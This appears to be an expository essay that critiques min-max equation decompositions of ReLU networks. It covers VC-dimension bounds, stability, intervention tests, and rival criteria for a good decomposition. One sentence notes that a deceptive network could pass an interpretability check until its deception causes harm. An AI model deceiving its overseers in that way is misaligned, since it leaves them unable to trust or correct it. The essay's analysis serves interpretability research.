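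In the logical-circuits paper, Snyder and Vishwanath used a different measure of size, the VC dimension, because they wanted to explain why very large networks can still do well on new examples. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways if they aren't in a row, but no set of four points allows all 16, so linear classifiers in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. A family with a low VC dimension cannot fit arbitrary labels, so a member that fits a large training set will probably also do well on new examples from the same source.

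A theorem that Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum published in 1995 limits the VC dimension of any family of classifiers described by a single logical formula. The limit is

2k·log₂(8esd),

where k is the number of adjustable constants in the formula, s is the number of inequalities, d is the highest degree of the polynomials in them, and e is about 2.718. For one linear classifier in the plane, k = 3 and s = d = 1, which gives about 27. The true value is 3, so the limit can be loose.

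Snyder and Vishwanath apply this formula to the shorter, yes-or-no version of their equation. In that version, s is the square of the number of gate patterns at the decision boundary. To find k, they merge neurons that switch together at the boundary, delete layers that then need only one neuron, and count the remaining weights. The number of remaining layers is d. The table compares the results with the limits that the same theorem gives from the architecture alone. The numbers of boundary patterns are in parentheses.

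| Hidden layers | Architecture alone | Easiest dataset | Second dataset | Hardest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,400 | 18 (1) | 380 (10) | 1,870 (38) |
| 6 | 101,000 | 74 (2) | 252 (8) | 806 (19) |
| 9 | 710,000 | 74 (2) | 335 (6) | 22,000 (144) |

The equation's capacity is always far below the architecture's, and about 2,000 times lower for the network that factored into six linear classifiers. The first two datasets support the paper's claim that its bounds are "extremely robust to increasing depth", but on the hardest dataset, going from six to nine hidden layers raises the capacity 27-fold. The paper reports only one network for each combination, so this could be an unlucky training run, but a measure that can jump this much is not robust to depth. The jump looks only fivefold in the paper's graphs because they show the square root of the capacity divided by the number of training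 examples.

The jump comes mostly from k, because the number of patterns enters only through a logarithm. With 144 patterns and at most nine layers, a capacity of 22,000 implies roughly 500 to 600 adjustable constants, about a third of the network's 1,743. The reduction is still substantial, but much smaller than on the other two datasets.

The capacity also doesn't guarantee good performance on new examples. The theorem gives that guarantee only if the family of classifiers is fixed before training, but here the family depends on the trained network's boundary patterns. If the family could be chosen after training, it could include only the trained network and have a VC dimension of zero. Snyder and Vishwanath acknowledge this condition and use the formula informally, as a measure of complexity. The formula is of limited use for comparing equations, because swapping the order of the minimum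 and maximum changes the groups of inputs but not k, s or d.

### Simple components or a simple rule

Expanding a network all the way to affine functions makes the components readable but not the rule that combines them, while stopping at a cut layer makes the rule readable but not the components. In the ECG study, Snyder and Vishwanath write that "something has to give".

The sawtooth function with 2ˢ affine pieces, which a network can compute in s stages, shows how this exchange works. Each stage takes a number h between 0 and 1 and computes min(2h, 2 − 2h), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. With ten stages, the function has 1,024 pieces. The first round of factoring gives two components, 2h and 2 − 2h, where h is now the nine-stage sawtooth with 512 pieces. The next round splits each of these in two, and so on:

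| Rounds of factoring | Components | Affine pieces in each component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2 | 512 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

The product is always 1,024, so each round moves complexity from the components into the rule without reducing the total. Many networks, such as the one that was reduced to six linear classifiers, are less extreme, but an analyst can't assume that expanding further will make the whole easier to understand.

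Folding the interval in half ten times is a much better description of the sawtooth. A short program could do this, so the function is simple by the third of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measures, despite its 1,024 pieces. A min-max equation cannot express repetition, so it has to list every combination.

One could measure how readable a rule is by giving people every component's answer and recording how quickly and accurately they work out the network's answer. The ECG equation would do very well, because it classifies a beat as normal only if all three components accept it. The standard for the published digit circuits was whether they fit on a page, which is a cruder measure.

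### Readable components

The ECG study calls a concept interpretable if a person can reasonably decide whether it applies to a given input. To turn this definition into a test, an analyst could describe a component after looking at some of the heartbeats, then ask several cardiologists to apply the description to other heartbeats. The description is clear if the cardiologists agree with one another, and correct if their answers also match the component's output.

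Snyder and Vishwanath did not try this and judged the pictures themselves. They point out that looking for the right concepts amounts to fitting a second model, which can also overfit. Testing on new beats would guard against that overfitting.

A factorization with more components also needs a more accurate description of each one. If three descriptions are each correct on 95% of beats, joining them with AND gives the network's answer on at least 85% of beats, because their errors affect at most 15%. With 20 components, the errors could add up to 100%, so the same calculation guarantees no accuracy. This is a reason to stop the expansion early, but only if the larger components can still be described accurately.

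### Stability

One can measure stability by retraining the network, sorting the same inputs with the new equation, and counting the pairs of inputs that are grouped together in one run but not the other. The circuits for points in a plane would do well by this measure, but the digit circuits differed between runs.

Two training runs may produce networks that work differently, and their equations should then differ too. Rewriting a network in an equivalent form should arguably change the equation less, since every output stays the same. The 2020 method does badly by this standard, because it gives different equations for R(1 − R(1 − x)) and R(x) − R(x − 1), which are the same function. Deriving the equation from the function alone avoids this, for instance by using the smallest difference of convex functions where it is unique, but the equation then no longer reflects how the network computes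 its output.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, since their features depend on the random seed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that these features are "underdetermined" as mechanisms. Stability is of little use without the other criteria, since the factorization N = φ₁, whose only component is the whole network, is perfectly stable but doesn't explain anything about the network.

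### Predictions about interventions

A component from the tree algorithm predicts what the network would output with certain gates frozen. An engineer can check the prediction by freezing those gates and comparing the outputs, and it will always be correct by construction. This separates the method from the coin-toss equation, whose components add a distance to the network's output and don't correspond to freezing any gates. But it doesn't help an analyst choose a cut layer or decide whether the minimum should come first, because the predictions are correct whichever option the analyst chooses.

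Testing the verbal descriptions would be more informative. The ECG pictures suggested that the network rejected some beats because the P wave was too deep. If so, making the P wave in such a recording shallower, and changing nothing else, should make the component accept it. If the component still rejects the beat, the deep P wave probably only occurred alongside whatever the network was responding to. The study includes no such experiment. In the digit circuit, replacing the component for fours did reduce the errors on fours, which is some evidence that its description was right.

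### Structure that is known in advance

Another way to test a method is to apply it to a network whose structure people already know. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduces a training method that can produce such networks. It assigns each neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the training objective for each connection, equal to the connection's length times the size of its weight, so training favors few and short connections. It also periodically swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the connections.

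One of their networks had to learn the function

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²).

The natural way to compute it is to find the sum of squares, I, and then take its square root. After training, one hidden layer had a single active neuron, and its value closely tracked I. The network's error was about ten times higher than with ordinary training, though still small.

A min-max equation could not have I as a useful component. A component has to equal the output on its region, and I equals √I only when I is 0 or 1. Suppose that a similar network used ReLU (theirs used a smooth activation) and that an analyst cut it at this neuron. The layers above might approximate the square root with

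min( (I + 1)/2, (I + 4)/4 ),

which is exact at I = 1 and I = 4. The two components are rescaled copies of I, and their regions meet at I = 2. The equation would therefore divide the inputs into those with small and large sums of squares. An analyst might notice that both components depend on the same quantity, but would have to look inside them to find it. The more general form g(h(x)), where h is the value of the neuron and g is the rest of the network, shows the known structure directly.

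The min-max form works better when the known structure is logical. For the refrigerator network, the algorithm returns min(x − 1, 5 − x), which expresses the two temperature limits. But someone who designed the network to measure the distance from 3 degrees would look for |x − 3| among the components and not find it. The result of a test for known structure therefore depends on which correct description the tester had in mind.

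Knowing the task also doesn't always reveal how a network performs it. Liu and colleagues trained another network to add numbers modulo 59, which works like a clock with 59 hours. It developed three parallel modules, and disabling any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They had not expected this structure, which they compare to majority voting. The comparison is loose, because a majority vote among three reliable modules would usually still give the right answer after losing one. Changing the starting weights by about a millionth altered some connections, although the network's overall shape stayed similar.

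Tests on known structure have since become common for methods that split a network's weights, such as Braun and colleagues' method. Bushnaq and colleagues cite work in which a later version of that method found induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence, in a small transformer trained on a toy task. The digit experiments are the nearest equivalent for min-max equations, but nobody knew beforehand whether those networks would distinguish individual digits.

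### Competing views of a good decomposition

These criteria conflict, so we need some idea of which matter most. Flint's 2020 essay *Search versus design* starts from how engineers come to trust what they build. A car is comprehensible because each part comes with a "helpful story", a simple and accurate account. A story is accurate if relying on it doesn't harm or surprise people. The essay calls something comprehensible if it consists of comprehensible parts joined by only a limited amount of construction.

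The ECG equation meets the second half of this definition because it only takes the minimum of three components, which is about as little construction as possible. It leaves the stories to the analyst. Flint expects this to be hard, because engineers shape a part and its story together, while training doesn't need to produce parts with simple stories. The essay also criticizes a method that approximates a network with a decision tree, because the two disagreed on 10 to 15% of test examples and the tree was no help in those cases. An exact equation removes this disagreement from the combining rule, but describing a component in words brings it back.

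Flint's standard is hard to apply in advance. To know that a story will never surprise anyone, we would already have to know how the component behaves on unusual inputs, which is what we wanted to learn from the story.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose to compare explanations by their virtues, as philosophers of science do. An explanation first has to be valid, which includes referring to real entities in the model. A min-max equation may already fail here, because the running network has no parts that correspond to the components. Among valid explanations, they give most weight to simplicity, to success on data that was not available when somebody devised the explanation, and to being "hard to vary". An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit raises

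log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

By this standard, the equation that the derivation gives for the two-neuron network is not good enough. With the minimum first, it is

min( max(−0.5, x − 0.5), max(1.5 − 2x, 1.5 − x) ),

and deleting 1.5 − 2x leaves every output unchanged. The shorter equation is equally accurate and less complex, so it scores higher. But the longer one also predicts what happens if the second neuron alone is frozen on, and the deletion destroys that prediction for negative inputs. Simplicity and correct predictions under intervention therefore favor different equations, even for two neurons.

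Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that virtues can conflict and suggest looking for the best trade-offs. This rules out explanations that are worse in every respect, but it can leave many others. The result also depends on how one measures simplicity. They report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length, instead of by the number of active features, avoided unwanted splitting of features and gave a unique answer. This supports using description length, but it also means that someone has to choose a measure of simplicity before using the virtues to choose an explanation.

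Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has a single best decomposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks how to carve a network "at its joints", and Williams and colleagues reply that this assumes the joints exist independently of what anyone wants to explain. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these levels is the only correct one. Similarly, the best decomposition of a network may depend on whether the aim is to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. Méloux and colleagues recommend stating the practical goals of an explanation explicitly.

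This view fits the 2020 method well, because the purpose can determine whether the minimum should come first and whether the boundary patterns are enough. However, the comparison with biology is weaker than it looks. Descriptions of organs and cells fit together because organs consist of cells, but two ways of grouping heartbeats can partly overlap without either being a more detailed version of the other. It can also be impossible to check whether a decomposition serves its purpose. If the aim is to detect deception, a decomposition that misses it may look as successful as a decomposition of an honest network until the deception causes harm.

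Bushnaq and colleagues look for the parts that a network causally uses. They require that the parts add up to the network's weights, and that removing any combination of parts an input doesn't need leaves the output for that input essentially unchanged. Braun and colleagues argue that parts which meet such conditions deserve to be called the network's mechanisms.

The removal test would be too weak if one applied it to a min-max equation instead of the weights. For each input to a plain minimum, one component equals the output and the others are never smaller, so one can delete any combination of the others without changing the result for that input. This also holds for the coin-toss equation. The requirement that the parts add up to the weights excludes the coin-toss equation, but the components of the ECG equation don't meet it either.

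It is less clear that real networks have such parts. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and add in a footnote that one must first accept that mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy examples. When they ran their method with different seeds, they found only partly similar pieces. If a network used everything on every input, there would be nothing to remove and their criterion would give no decomposition, although the network would still have a min-max equation.
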